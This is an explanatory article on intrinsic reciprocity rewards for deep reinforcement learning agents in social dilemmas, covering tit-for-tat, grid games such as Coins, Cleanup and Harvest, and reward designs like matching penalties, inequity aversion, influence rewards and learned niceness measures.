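# Intrinsic reciprocity rewards that make deep reinforcement learning agents match their co-players' cooperativeness

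## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and learning agents

An intrinsic reciprocity reward is an extra term in an artificial agent's learning signal that rewards it for being about as cooperative towards other agents as they have been towards it. Researchers add such terms to deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. They do this because agents rewarded only for their own gains tend to do badly together in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Overfishing is an example. The idea for these rewards goes back to an older finding about reciprocity in the simplest social dilemma, a game with two players and two moves.

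### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
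| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

When a social dilemma is repeated, players' incentives change because each can respond to what the other did last time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) points out that even egoists have a reason to cooperate if they do not know when the game will end, since the other player may always punish a defection in a later round. His example of a reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 200 rounds, a partner who always cooperates with tit-for-tat scores 600 points. A partner who always defects scores 4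 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 203, while tit-for-tat scores 199. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, but it does well overall because so many of its partners cooperate with it and both score close to 600.

Axelrod tested this by inviting people to submit strategies and playing them all against each other. The first tournament, described in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), had 14 entries and games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both that tournament and the second. Gaffney (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament's entries running again and found again that tit-for-tat won and that successful strategies tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive.

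Axelrod traced the success of tit-for-tat to four properties, which designers of learning agents still use as a checklist. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gloss them roughly as follows:

- Nice: start by cooperating. (A stricter reading is never to be the first to defect.)
- Clear: be easy to understand, so that a partner can adapt.
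- Provocable: retaliate when the partner behaves badly.
- Forgiving: cooperate again once the partner does.

Tit-for-tat is less forgiving than it looks. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting one another from then on and average 2 points a round instead of 3. The retaliation ends at once if the partner keeps cooperating through it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, count error correction among the strategy's strengths, which is true with that kind of partner.

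### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward, and repeats this many thousands of times. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

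Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Eccles and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use 0.96 and much shorter games.

Whether reciprocity works on an agent also depends on how patient the agent is, which the discount factor γ measures. Against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs in the table, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting for ever is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is worth more whenever γ is above one third. The agents in these experiments have discount factors far above that, so impatience is unlikely to explain their failures to cooperate. More likely, their partners do not behave in a way that makes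 cooperating more rewarding than defecting.

The *state value* V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if all agents keep following their current policies. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and all agents then follow their current policies. The difference Q − V measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Some reciprocity rewards use a variant of this difference that measures how one agent's action affects another agent's expected return.

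Most of the agents in this literature learn by *policy-gradient* training, which changes the network's weights to make actions more likely if their results were better than V predicted and less likely if they were worse. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) does this with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used 24 copies. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much each update can change the policy.

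These methods work best when the environment is stationary, which it isn't when the other player is also learning. Suppose an agent has found that taking its partner's coins brings no retaliation. Its Q estimates for those actions reflect how the partner behaved in recent games, but the partner has been updating its own policy all the while. Leibo and colleagues describe the other player's learning, as one player experiences it, as a slow change in the rules of the environment.

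A *selfish learner*, which Zhou and colleagues call a naive learner, learns only from its *environment reward* (the reward given by the game itself) and treats other agents as part of the environment. It adjusts to what its partner does now but ignores how its own actions will affect what the partner learns to do later. If the partner's moves do not yet depend on what the learner did, defecting earns one extra point every round, so both players drift towards defection. Zhou and colleagues ran two such learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where steady cooperation gives each player about −1 a round and steady defection about −2. Both players ended at −1.98.

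### Sequential social dilemmas

A real dilemma rarely comes down to one labelled choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma*, in which cooperating and defecting are courses of behaviour that unfold over many steps. They start from the four payoffs of the matrix game: R for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P for mutual defection (1), S for the cooperator whose partner defects (0) and T for the defector whose partner cooperates (4). A matrix game is a social dilemma when

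- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation also beats taking turns to exploit each other;
- T > R (*greed*: exploiting a cooperator pays more than joining in), or P > S (*fear*: defecting is safer when the partner may defect), or both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. To apply the same test to a longer game, the researcher chooses one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other, and enters the average returns in a two-by-two payoff matrix. If these payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as in a one-shot social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

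Sorting policies into cooperative and defecting sets takes judgement. Leibo and colleagues note that cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so the researcher has to choose a way to measure it and set two thresholds. Policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set. In their game Gathering, where two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, they measured how often a policy fired the beam. A different measure might put the same policy in a different set.

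A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a *Schelling diagram*. For one agent in a group of N, it plots the agent's payoff from cooperating, C(ℓ), and from defecting, D(ℓ), against ℓ, the number of other agents who cooperate. The group faces a dilemma if full cooperation earns the agent more than full defection, C(N − 1) > D(0), and more than being the only cooperator, C(N − 1) > C(0), but defecting still earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, when many do, or both. The motive to defect is called fear when few others cooperate and greed when many do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C runs from 0 to 3 and D from 1 to 4, so defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does.

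Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* when defecting is the best plan in the short term but harms the group later. The delay makes cooperation harder to learn, because the agent has to connect an apple it ate early in the game with the shortage that followed.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Three grid games carry most of the evidence on reciprocity rewards.

**Coins** has two players on a 5 × 5 board, each with their own colour. Coins of both colours appear at random, and picking up any coin earns 1 point. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the joint score falls by 1. In Eccles and colleagues' version, a game lasts 500 steps and each empty square produces a coin with probability 0.005 per step, so the best possible joint score is about 50. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's original, training games ended at random, after 500 steps on average.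 Players they trained selfishly took coins of both colours and averaged 2 points each when paired with each other. Players trained on the sum of both scores averaged 68.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Eccles and colleagues rebuilt the game and therefore chose not to compare their scores with earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues shortened the game to 32 steps, and they give the penalty as −1 in their text but −2 in a figure caption, so readers have to check the published code to see which value they used. The difference matters for the baseline, because two players who take coins regardless of colour earn a combined average of zero per coin if the penalty is 2, but half a point per coin if it is 1.

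**Cleanup** is a public goods dilemma, one in which somebody has to pay a private cost for a benefit everyone shares. Five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in a field. The apples depend on a river some distance away, where new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste, the fewer apples, and at saturation none grow. Each game of 1,000 steps begins just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Agents have a cleaning beam for this, which earns nothing, and any agent that goes to the river leaves the apples to the rest. (The appendix of Hughes and colleagues prints the chance of an apple as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. That would make a dirtier river more fruitful, against their own main text, and is presumably a slip.)

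**Harvest** is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to use up a shared resource. As before, each apple earns 1 point and a game lasts 1,000 steps, but here regrowth depends on how many apples remain within two squares, counted along rows and columns. With no apples in that range, nothing grows back. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.005 with one apple (a wait of about 200 steps), 0.02 with two (about 50 steps) and 0.05 with three or more (about 20 steps). Picking from a dense clump therefore does little harm, but taking the last apple of a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

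In both Cleanup and Harvest, agents can also fire a *fining beam*. When it hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. A miss has no penalty. An earlier version of Harvest instead had a beam that put the target out of play for a while. To test whether the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by barring them from sparse apple patches in Harvest or removing their ability to clean in Cleanup. The Schelling diagrams they drew from the results confirmed that both games are.

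### Why tit-for-tat does not carry over

To play tit-for-tat, an agent must know what its partner just did and have a move that does the same in return. In these games it has neither. A step to the left in Coins may lead a player to its own coin or to its partner's, and stealing a coin takes several such steps. An agent eating apples in Cleanup may be free-riding, or it may be doing its share while others clean; Eccles and colleagues observe that the best joint plans have some agents at the river and others in the field. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent sees only a 15 × 15 window of the map, so it may not see what its partners do. Even after an agent has judged that its partner was, say, moderately helpful, it must still learn how to be moderately helpful in return.

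Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with this by training one cooperative and one selfish policy in advance and writing a rule for switching between them. The alternative is to leave the game and the learning algorithm as they are and change what the agent learns from:

training reward = environment reward + weight × intrinsic reward

An *intrinsic reward* is a term that the designer adds to the game's own reward. Eccles and colleagues use it to reward an agent for matching its partner's cooperativeness, and Hughes and colleagues use it to penalise unequal rewards between players. The agent then has to learn by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the extra reward. A partner without the intrinsic reward learns only from the game's reward, so the added term can change that partner's behaviour only through the way the agent plays.

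## What makes a reward reciprocal

A reciprocity reward gives an agent a bonus for being kind, and the size of the bonus depends on how kind its partner has been. A fixed bonus for every kind act can also make an agent more cooperative, but the agent will learn to be kind to everyone, including partners who exploit it.

### The test

Write I(a, b) for the intrinsic reward an agent gets when it makes move a and its partner has made move b. Each move is either C (cooperate) or D (defect). The bonus for cooperating is then

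bonus(b) = I(C, b) − I(D, b)

The reward is reciprocal if bonus(C) is positive and larger than bonus(D). When kindness comes in degrees, the reward is reciprocal if an extra unit of kindness earns more the kinder the partner has been.

The economist Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used the idea behind this test to argue that simple altruism cannot explain how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, each player gets 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. So anyone who cares a fixed amount about the partner and cooperates with cooperators must also cooperate with defectors.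 People who cooperate only with cooperators must care more about a partner who treats them well.

With Rabin's numbers, an altruist who values each of the partner's points at w gets a bonus of 4w in one case and 5w in the other, only because the act does more good in the second case. Bonuses should therefore be compared per point of benefit to the partner. With the payoffs used below, cooperating always gives the partner 3 points, so comparing total bonuses gives the same result.

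### Four rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 from the earlier table, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point whatever the partner does, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than 1. The thresholds below were calculated for this report and are not published results. They assume a single round in which the agent already knows its partner's move.

| Intrinsic reward | Bonus for cooperating with a cooperator | Bonus for cooperating with a defector | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
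|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching penalty, weight c | c | −c | c > 1 | never |
| Weight w on the partner's payoff | 3w | 3w | w > 1/3 | w > 1/3 |
| Inequity aversion, weights α and β | 4β | −4α | β > 1/4 | never |
| Shared team reward | 3 | 3 | always | always |

A matching penalty lowers an agent's reward when its action differs from its partner's. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the intrinsic reward can be −c(own action − partner's action)². When the partner cooperates, the agent gets 4 − c for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is better if c is above 1. When the partner defects, the agent gets −c for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so defecting is always better. Eccles and colleagues use a penalty of this form, but compare running totals over many actions.

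Multiplying out the square shows where the reciprocity comes from:

−c(own − partner's)² = 2c × own × partner's − c × own² − c × partner's²

The bonus depends on the partner only through the product of the two players' cooperation. Economists often write such a product directly. In *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018), a player's utility is its material payoff plus a sensitivity constant times its own kindness times the partner's kindness, where unkindness counts as negative. The Reciprocators of Zhou and colleagues also have a product reward. With only two moves, a product and a matching penalty can give exactly the same bonuses, but they differ when kindness has degrees. If the partner is mildly kind, a matching penalty is smallest when the agent is mildly kind too, while a product keeps growing as the agent becomes kinder.

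**Weight on the partner's payoff.** Suppose the agent's reward includes w times its partner's payoff. Cooperating raises that payoff from 0 to 3 if the partner cooperates and from 1 to 4 if it defects. The agent gains a bonus of 3w either way, so no fixed w makes it cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A weight whose sign depended on the partner's conduct would. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train one policy that adds an estimate of the partner's value to the agent's own and another that subtracts it, then switch between them according to the partner's conduct. This produces reciprocity by changing the agent's value estimates, without changing its reward.

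**Inequity aversion.** For two players, the penalty that Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics is

I = −α × max(partner's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

They describe α as a simple model of envy and β as one of guilt. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 4 points ahead and loses 4β, so cooperating is better if β is above 1/4. An agent that cooperates with a defector finishes 4 points behind and gets −4α instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so defecting is always better.

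Inequity aversion passes the test here partly because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player falls behind only when its partner exploits it. The formula itself compares payoffs and has no term for how the partner behaved. If a partner is ahead because it is faster or luckier, the same penalty encourages the agent to hurt a partner that has done no harm. The thresholds also do not apply to Hughes and colleagues' longer games, where the penalty compares smoothed rewards over time.

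**Shared team reward.** Each agent's training reward is the sum of both payoffs, which is the same as setting w to 1. Cooperating raises the sum from 4 to 6 if the co-player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if it defects, so the agent cooperates with everyone.

### The case against a shared team reward

If a designer controls every agent, a shared reward removes the dilemma, and it can work well for pairs. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tests this in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Players trained on the sum of both rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth and averaged 0, while selfishly trained players tried to score and averaged −5.9.

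An agent trained on a team reward can be exploited by a partner that does not share the reward. Against a selfish player, the team-reward policy scored 18.4 points less than a selfish policy did in the same position. Its partner gained 12.3 points by playing selfishly instead of cooperatively, so a selfish learner paired with such an agent has an incentive to stay selfish. Over 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional cooperator loses to a constant defector by 800 points, while tit-for-tat loses by only 4.

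Eccles et al. and Hughes et al. also object that team rewards produce *lazy agents*. Suppose five agents in Cleanup share one reward, and one wanders in a corner while the other four clean the river and pick apples. The wanderer gets the same reward as the others, so policy-gradient training makes its wandering more likely. In larger groups, each agent's actions explain less of the reward. Eccles et al. add that agents outside the laboratory often cannot see one another's rewards. This objection applies equally to inequity aversion, which compares those rewards.

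### Two matching agents

So far the partner's move has been fixed. If both players have the matching penalty, each player's best move depends on the other's. With c = 2, their training rewards are as follows.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Row player defects | 2, −2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two *Nash equilibria*, meaning pairs of moves from which neither player gains by changing only its own move. One is mutual cooperation, since switching to defection lowers a player's reward from 3 to 2. The other is mutual defection, since switching to cooperation lowers it from 1 to −2. Both are equilibria for every c above 1, but below 1 only mutual defection is.

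Both players are better off cooperating, but that does not mean they will learn to. Suppose one player expects the other to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then earns more on average only if

p > (c + 1) / 2c

That is 75% when c = 2 and 55% when c = 10, and no weight brings it down to 50%. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, the expected matching penalty is the same for both moves, so defecting is better by the one point it gains. Two matching agents that start out choosing at random therefore tend to drift into mutual defection. A matching reward strengthens whatever pattern already exists, so the cooperation has to come from something else. In Eccles and colleagues' design, it comes from the innovator, a selfish learner that can discover that cooperation pays. They therefore interpret Axelrod's "nice" as a requirement that imitators should not behave badly early in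 training, before innovators have had a chance to discover this.

Inequity aversion with β above 1/4 has the same two equilibria, as does any reward whose bonus is above 1 towards cooperators and below 1 towards defectors. But these rewards can make cooperation worthwhile even when the partner is less likely to cooperate. With α = 0 and β = 0.75, an agent gains by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than a third of the time. The drawback is that an agent that responds only to its partner's average cooperation rate will still cooperate with a partner who defects in 60% of rounds.

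Rabin's model of human fairness has the same structure. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when the stakes are small enough for fairness to outweigh the gain from defecting.

### Copying a partner's policy

Tit-for-tat reciprocates by copying its partner's last move. This may not work in a game like Coins, where the same move can be harmless when one player makes it but steal a coin when the other does.

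A reward can influence what a partner learns only if its measure of the partner's kindness includes the partner's conduct in the current game. Otherwise, an agent could learn over thousands of games to act as its partner usually acts, without responding to what the partner is doing now. A partner that tried defecting would then suffer no consequences before the game ended, and its learning algorithm would get no signal to make defection less likely. Eccles and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by removing the reward for matching cooperativeness and keeping only a penalty for departing from the innovator's policy. The group did no better than purely selfish agents.

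### Rewarding influence of any kind

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do. Their agent receives a weighted sum of its environment reward and an influence reward. For agent k, the influence reward at each step is

influence = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

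The first distribution inside the brackets gives the probabilities of agent j's next action, given the situation sⱼ and what agent k actually did. The second replaces k's action with others it might have taken and averages j's action probabilities, weighted by how likely k was to take each action. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if k's action made no difference to j's action probabilities.

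The influence reward is not a reciprocity reward, because its formula has no term for whether k's influence helps anyone or for how j has treated k. Suppose j cleans the river with probability 0.9 if k approaches and 0.1 if k stays away, and k does each half the time, so that j cleans with probability 0.5 on average. Approaching raises that probability to 0.9 and staying away lowers it to 0.1, but both give k the same influence reward of about 0.37. Zhou and colleagues criticise the reward on similar grounds, and Jaques and colleagues themselves note that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

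The influence reward nevertheless produced cooperation in both Cleanup and Harvest. Groups containing influence-rewarded agents eventually collected significantly more than groups of ordinary A3C agents. They also did better than agents that could see one another's actions but had no influence reward, so the extra information alone does not explain the gain. These results come from the best settings found for each method, with five random seeds.

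One Cleanup run suggests how the influence worked. The influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movements that there were apples outside their field of view. This information was useful to them, but the influencer was not repaying anyone by providing it.

Jaques and colleagues also applied the influence reward to messages sent over a separate channel. Harmful influence is harder there because a listener trained only on environment reward can learn to ignore useless messages. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on influence alone. In another version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and computed its influence reward from those predictions, so it did not need access to their policies.

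### Human conditional cooperation

Many people contribute more to a common pot when others contribute more. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of a standard experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found that this pattern was the most common. In the version described in *The determinants of trust*, four people each receive 10 units and state how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so for each unit contributed, the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 0.4 each. The slope of a person's stated contributions against the others' average measures conditional cooperation, and the researchers also use it as a proxy for reciprocity.

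A slope describes behaviour but doesn't identify the motive behind it. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* considers reciprocity, conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion and anchoring as possible explanations. Researchers dispute the role of confusion. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when playing with computerised groupmates, and attributes most apparent altruism to self-interested people still learning the game. A later study estimated that 4% of participants or fewer misunderstood. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74% of participants in one of that study's experiments got a different comprehension question wrong.

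The designer of an artificial agent, by contrast, knows the motive because they wrote it into the reward, but has to find out whether the agent has learned to behave accordingly.

Human reciprocity also differs from cooperating for future gain. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) call people reciprocal only if they return kindness even when doing so brings them no future gain. Agents with a reciprocity reward fit that description, because the reward makes returning kindness worthwhile even in the last round.

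### Bad luck, helplessness and accidents

The test requires a measure of the partner's kindness, and it is not always obvious what that measure should count.

A well-meaning partner can still cause a bad outcome through bad luck. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player divide $10 by choosing among three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but each could produce any of the three. The other player could then respond. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer's summary, these responses depended heavily on how the die fell and less on which die the first player had picked. *To Punish or to Leave* proposes that people consider only intention when choosing whom to play with next, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do.

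An agent that judges its partner by outcomes can also fail to punish harmful behavior. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed their Pong game so that conceding a point lost the player 20 points with probability 0.1 instead of 2 points every time. The average loss was the same, but long stretches often passed without one. Under the original scoring, the partner of an agent that judged by its own past rewards did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. In 1,000-step games with the risky scoring, that partner did 5.7 points better by defecting. When the agent instead judged actions by their expected consequences, cooperating was still 2.5 points better. The measures used by Eccles and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues also depend on expected consequences, so agents using them should not punish bad luck as long as the estimates are accurate. Inequity aversion depends only on the rewards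 received, so it makes no allowance for bad luck.

People judge a partner less harshly for not helping when it had no better option. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students to rate the kindness of various divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 to +100. When the divider could choose any split, keeping 8 francs and giving 2 scored −71.9. When that was the only split available, it scored −31.5, and when all the alternatives were even less generous, it scored −9.1. Their theory therefore multiplies the outcome by an intention factor between 0 and 1.

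Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure a partner's kindness relative to the midpoint between the most and the least the partner could have given, ignoring inefficient options. Giving someone 1 point is kind if the alternative was 0 and unkind if it was 3. A partner with no choice is neither kind nor unkind and scores zero. A cruder measure, such as how much waste an agent has cleaned from the river, gives the same score to an agent that cannot reach the river as to one that refuses to go there.

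The same question arises when a partner helps without meaning to. In Rabin's model, a player does not reciprocate forced cooperation, and defects. A matching agent with c above 1 cooperates, because its penalty depends only on what the partner did. People fall in between. Students in Falk and Fischbacher's study rated a gift of 8 francs at +62.0 when the giver had a free choice and at +41.1 when the giver had no alternative. In experiments that Falk and Fischbacher cite, people also reciprocated randomly generated "kindness", though less strongly.

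There is a good case for repaying accidental help when the goal is to train other agents. A selfish learner first cooperates by accident, while trying actions at random. If no reward follows, it won't learn to repeat those actions.

The same goes for purely self-interested help. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe a firm that pays a high wage because it expects the worker to respond with high effort, which leaves both better off. Under Rabin's definition the high wage is not kind, since a low wage would have been worse for the firm too, so the worker has no kindness to reciprocate and doesn't respond with high effort. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition counts the wage as kind. A selfish learner that has come to cooperate because it benefits from cooperating is like this firm. If a reciprocity reward counted only sacrifices as kind, an agent with that reward would stop reciprocating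 just when the selfish learner had learned to cooperate.

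## How an agent's cooperativeness is measured

To match or repay its partner's cooperativeness, an agent needs a numerical measure of it at every step of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's last move is enough. In longer games, the designer can list the cooperative and uncooperative acts in advance, have the agent learn how its partner's acts affect its own return, or train a classifier to recognise cooperative play. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found that there was little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness and that many measures were subjective or only made sense for one task.

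### Hand-written scores

The simplest measures that Eccles and colleagues use are counts. Each act gets a value n, and an agent's *niceness* N is the sum of these values, with older acts counting for less:

N = nₜ + 0.95nₜ₋₁ + 0.95²nₜ₋₂ + …

The values depend on the game:

- In Coins, picking up a coin of the partner's colour counts as −1 and everything else as 0.
- In Cleanup, an action that removes waste counts as 1 and everything else as 0.
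- In Harvest, each apple eaten counts as the number of other apples within two squares of it, up to a maximum of 3.

A theft in Coins lowers a player's cooperativeness score by 1 at first, but this penalty shrinks to 0.36 after 20 steps and to less than 0.05 after 60. A game lasts 500 steps, so a player that stops stealing has plenty of time for its score to recover.

In the Harvest formula as Eccles and colleagues print it, an agent's score decays each time it eats an apple. An agent that has eaten many apples therefore scores about 20 times its average neighbour count, however fast it eats. If the score decayed at every step instead, fast eaters would have an advantage. An agent that ate an apple with one neighbour every two steps would score about 10, while a more careful agent that ate one with three neighbours every ten steps would score only 7.5. But the printed formula oddly gives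 a score of 0 both to an agent that eats nothing and to one that has only ever eaten the last apple of a patch.

To compute these scores, an agent must observe what its partner did, but not what reward anyone received. The scores also let Eccles and colleagues study how agents respond to reciprocity without requiring them to learn what to reciprocate. However, someone has to know the game well enough to write the score, and even then it is approximate. In Harvest, an apple with three neighbours counts three times as much as an apple with one, although it is ten times as likely to regrow at each step. In Cleanup, an agent eating apples in the field scores 0 even when the group already has enough cleaners.

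Hand-written scores are still common. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fast social dilemma games, uses a separate measure for each game because returns alone do not fully capture how agents behave. In Coins, the measure is the number of coins a player collects in its own colour. A player who takes every coin within reach can score just as high as one who leaves its partner's coins alone.

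Zhou and colleagues instead report the share of a player's coins that are its own colour, which does distinguish those two players. But a player who picks up only one coin, of its own colour, scores 100%, so they also counted coins. The count mattered when they paired a selfish learner with MFOS (model-free opponent shaping), an agent that practises over many training runs how to influence a partner's learning. The selfish learner collected far fewer coins than usual because MFOS reached them first.

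### The niceness network

Eccles and colleagues' second measure is a neural network that learns which acts are kind. It makes two estimates of the future return of the imitator, the agent with the matching reward. V(s) is the return the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect when the innovator also takes action a. Then

niceness of the action = Q(s, a) − V(s)

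An action's niceness is how much better off it leaves the imitator than the innovator's usual behaviour would. The imitator adds up these values over time, with the same decay factor of 0.95 per step.

The network learns from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's rewards. At each step it compares its prediction with the reward received plus its prediction for the next state, and adjusts to reduce the difference. Eccles and colleagues set the discount factor for these predictions to 0.9 in Coins and 0.99 in Cleanup and Harvest, so an effect ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value in Coins and 90% in the other two games. These values suit the games because a stolen coin hurts its owner immediately, while a cleaner river produces apples later.

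The imitator must also score its own conduct, but it cannot observe the innovator's rewards, so it feeds its own states and actions into the same network. The network then estimates how much the imitator would have gained if the innovator had done what the imitator just did. This estimate is a fair measure of the imitator's kindness only if the roles are symmetric, meaning that both agents have the same actions and payoffs and observe any given situation in the same way.

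Coins does not meet this condition as it stands. Suppose the innovator owns the red coins and the imitator the blue ones. The network learns that picking up blue coins is harmful, so it would give the imitator a lower score for collecting its own coins. Eccles and colleagues solved this by swapping the colours in the innovator's observations, so that each player's own coins look the same to the network. They say their method does not apply to games where the players' roles really differ.

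**Rare actions.** The network can only learn about actions that the innovator takes. If the innovator almost never cleans the river, the network's estimate for cleaning is little better than a guess, and an imitator that cleans often gets an unreliable score. To correct this, Eccles and colleagues have the network estimate the innovator's policy too, and add a penalty to the imitator's training:

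policy-imitation loss = c × KL[ imitator's policy ‖ estimated innovator's policy ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the imitator often does something that the innovator rarely does. Suppose the imitator takes each of two actions half the time. The divergence is 0.14 if the innovator takes the first action 25% of the time, and 1.61 if it takes that action only 1% of the time. The weight c is 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in the other games.

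Imitators often produced cooperation without this loss, but in Cleanup the results varied more between random seeds. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the estimates carry over fairly well because some acts help or harm others whatever policies the agents follow. The correction also discourages the imitator from trying anything the innovator does not do, including kind acts.

The same two problems arise when an agent uses its own experience to judge how well others are doing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train each agent to predict its own rewards and then apply the prediction to what other agents do. An agent that only cleans may stop seeing apple rewards, so its predictions for apples get worse. To prevent this without constraining the agent's policy, they store past rewarding moments and retrain on them. They also tested unequal rewards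 by making apples worth 2 points to two of five agents. Although each agent then judged others by what an apple was worth to itself, the poorest agent still ended up better off than when agents saw the true rewards.

**Checking the network.** Coins is a good game for checking the niceness network because it is obvious which acts are harmful. Eccles and colleagues ran 100 episodes with the final policies of one innovator and one imitator and averaged the network's scores for the innovator's actions:

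| Innovator's action | Average niceness |
|---|---|
| Picks up the imitator's coin | −0.35 |
| Picks up its own coin | −0.004 |
| Picks up no coin | 0.007 |

The scores are in the right order, and harmless actions correctly score near zero. The score for theft looks small given that the imitator loses 2 points, probably because the network spreads the negative score over several steps. In an example from the first episode, the innovator got negative scores for moving towards the imitator's coin. By the time it stands next to the coin, V already includes much of the expected loss, so the theft itself gets a smaller negative score.

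The check covers only the innovator's actions, which are the kind of data the network trained on. It does not test the network's scores for the imitator, where the symmetry and rare-action problems arise.

### Value influence

Zhou and colleagues measure how much one agent's action changes another agent's expected return. For agent i's influence on agent j, the formula is

value influence = Qⱼ(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Qⱼ(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

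Here a is the combined action of all agents, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i takes action b. The second term, a *counterfactual baseline*, holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over agent i's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. The niceness network's estimates instead average over what the imitator might be doing at the same time.

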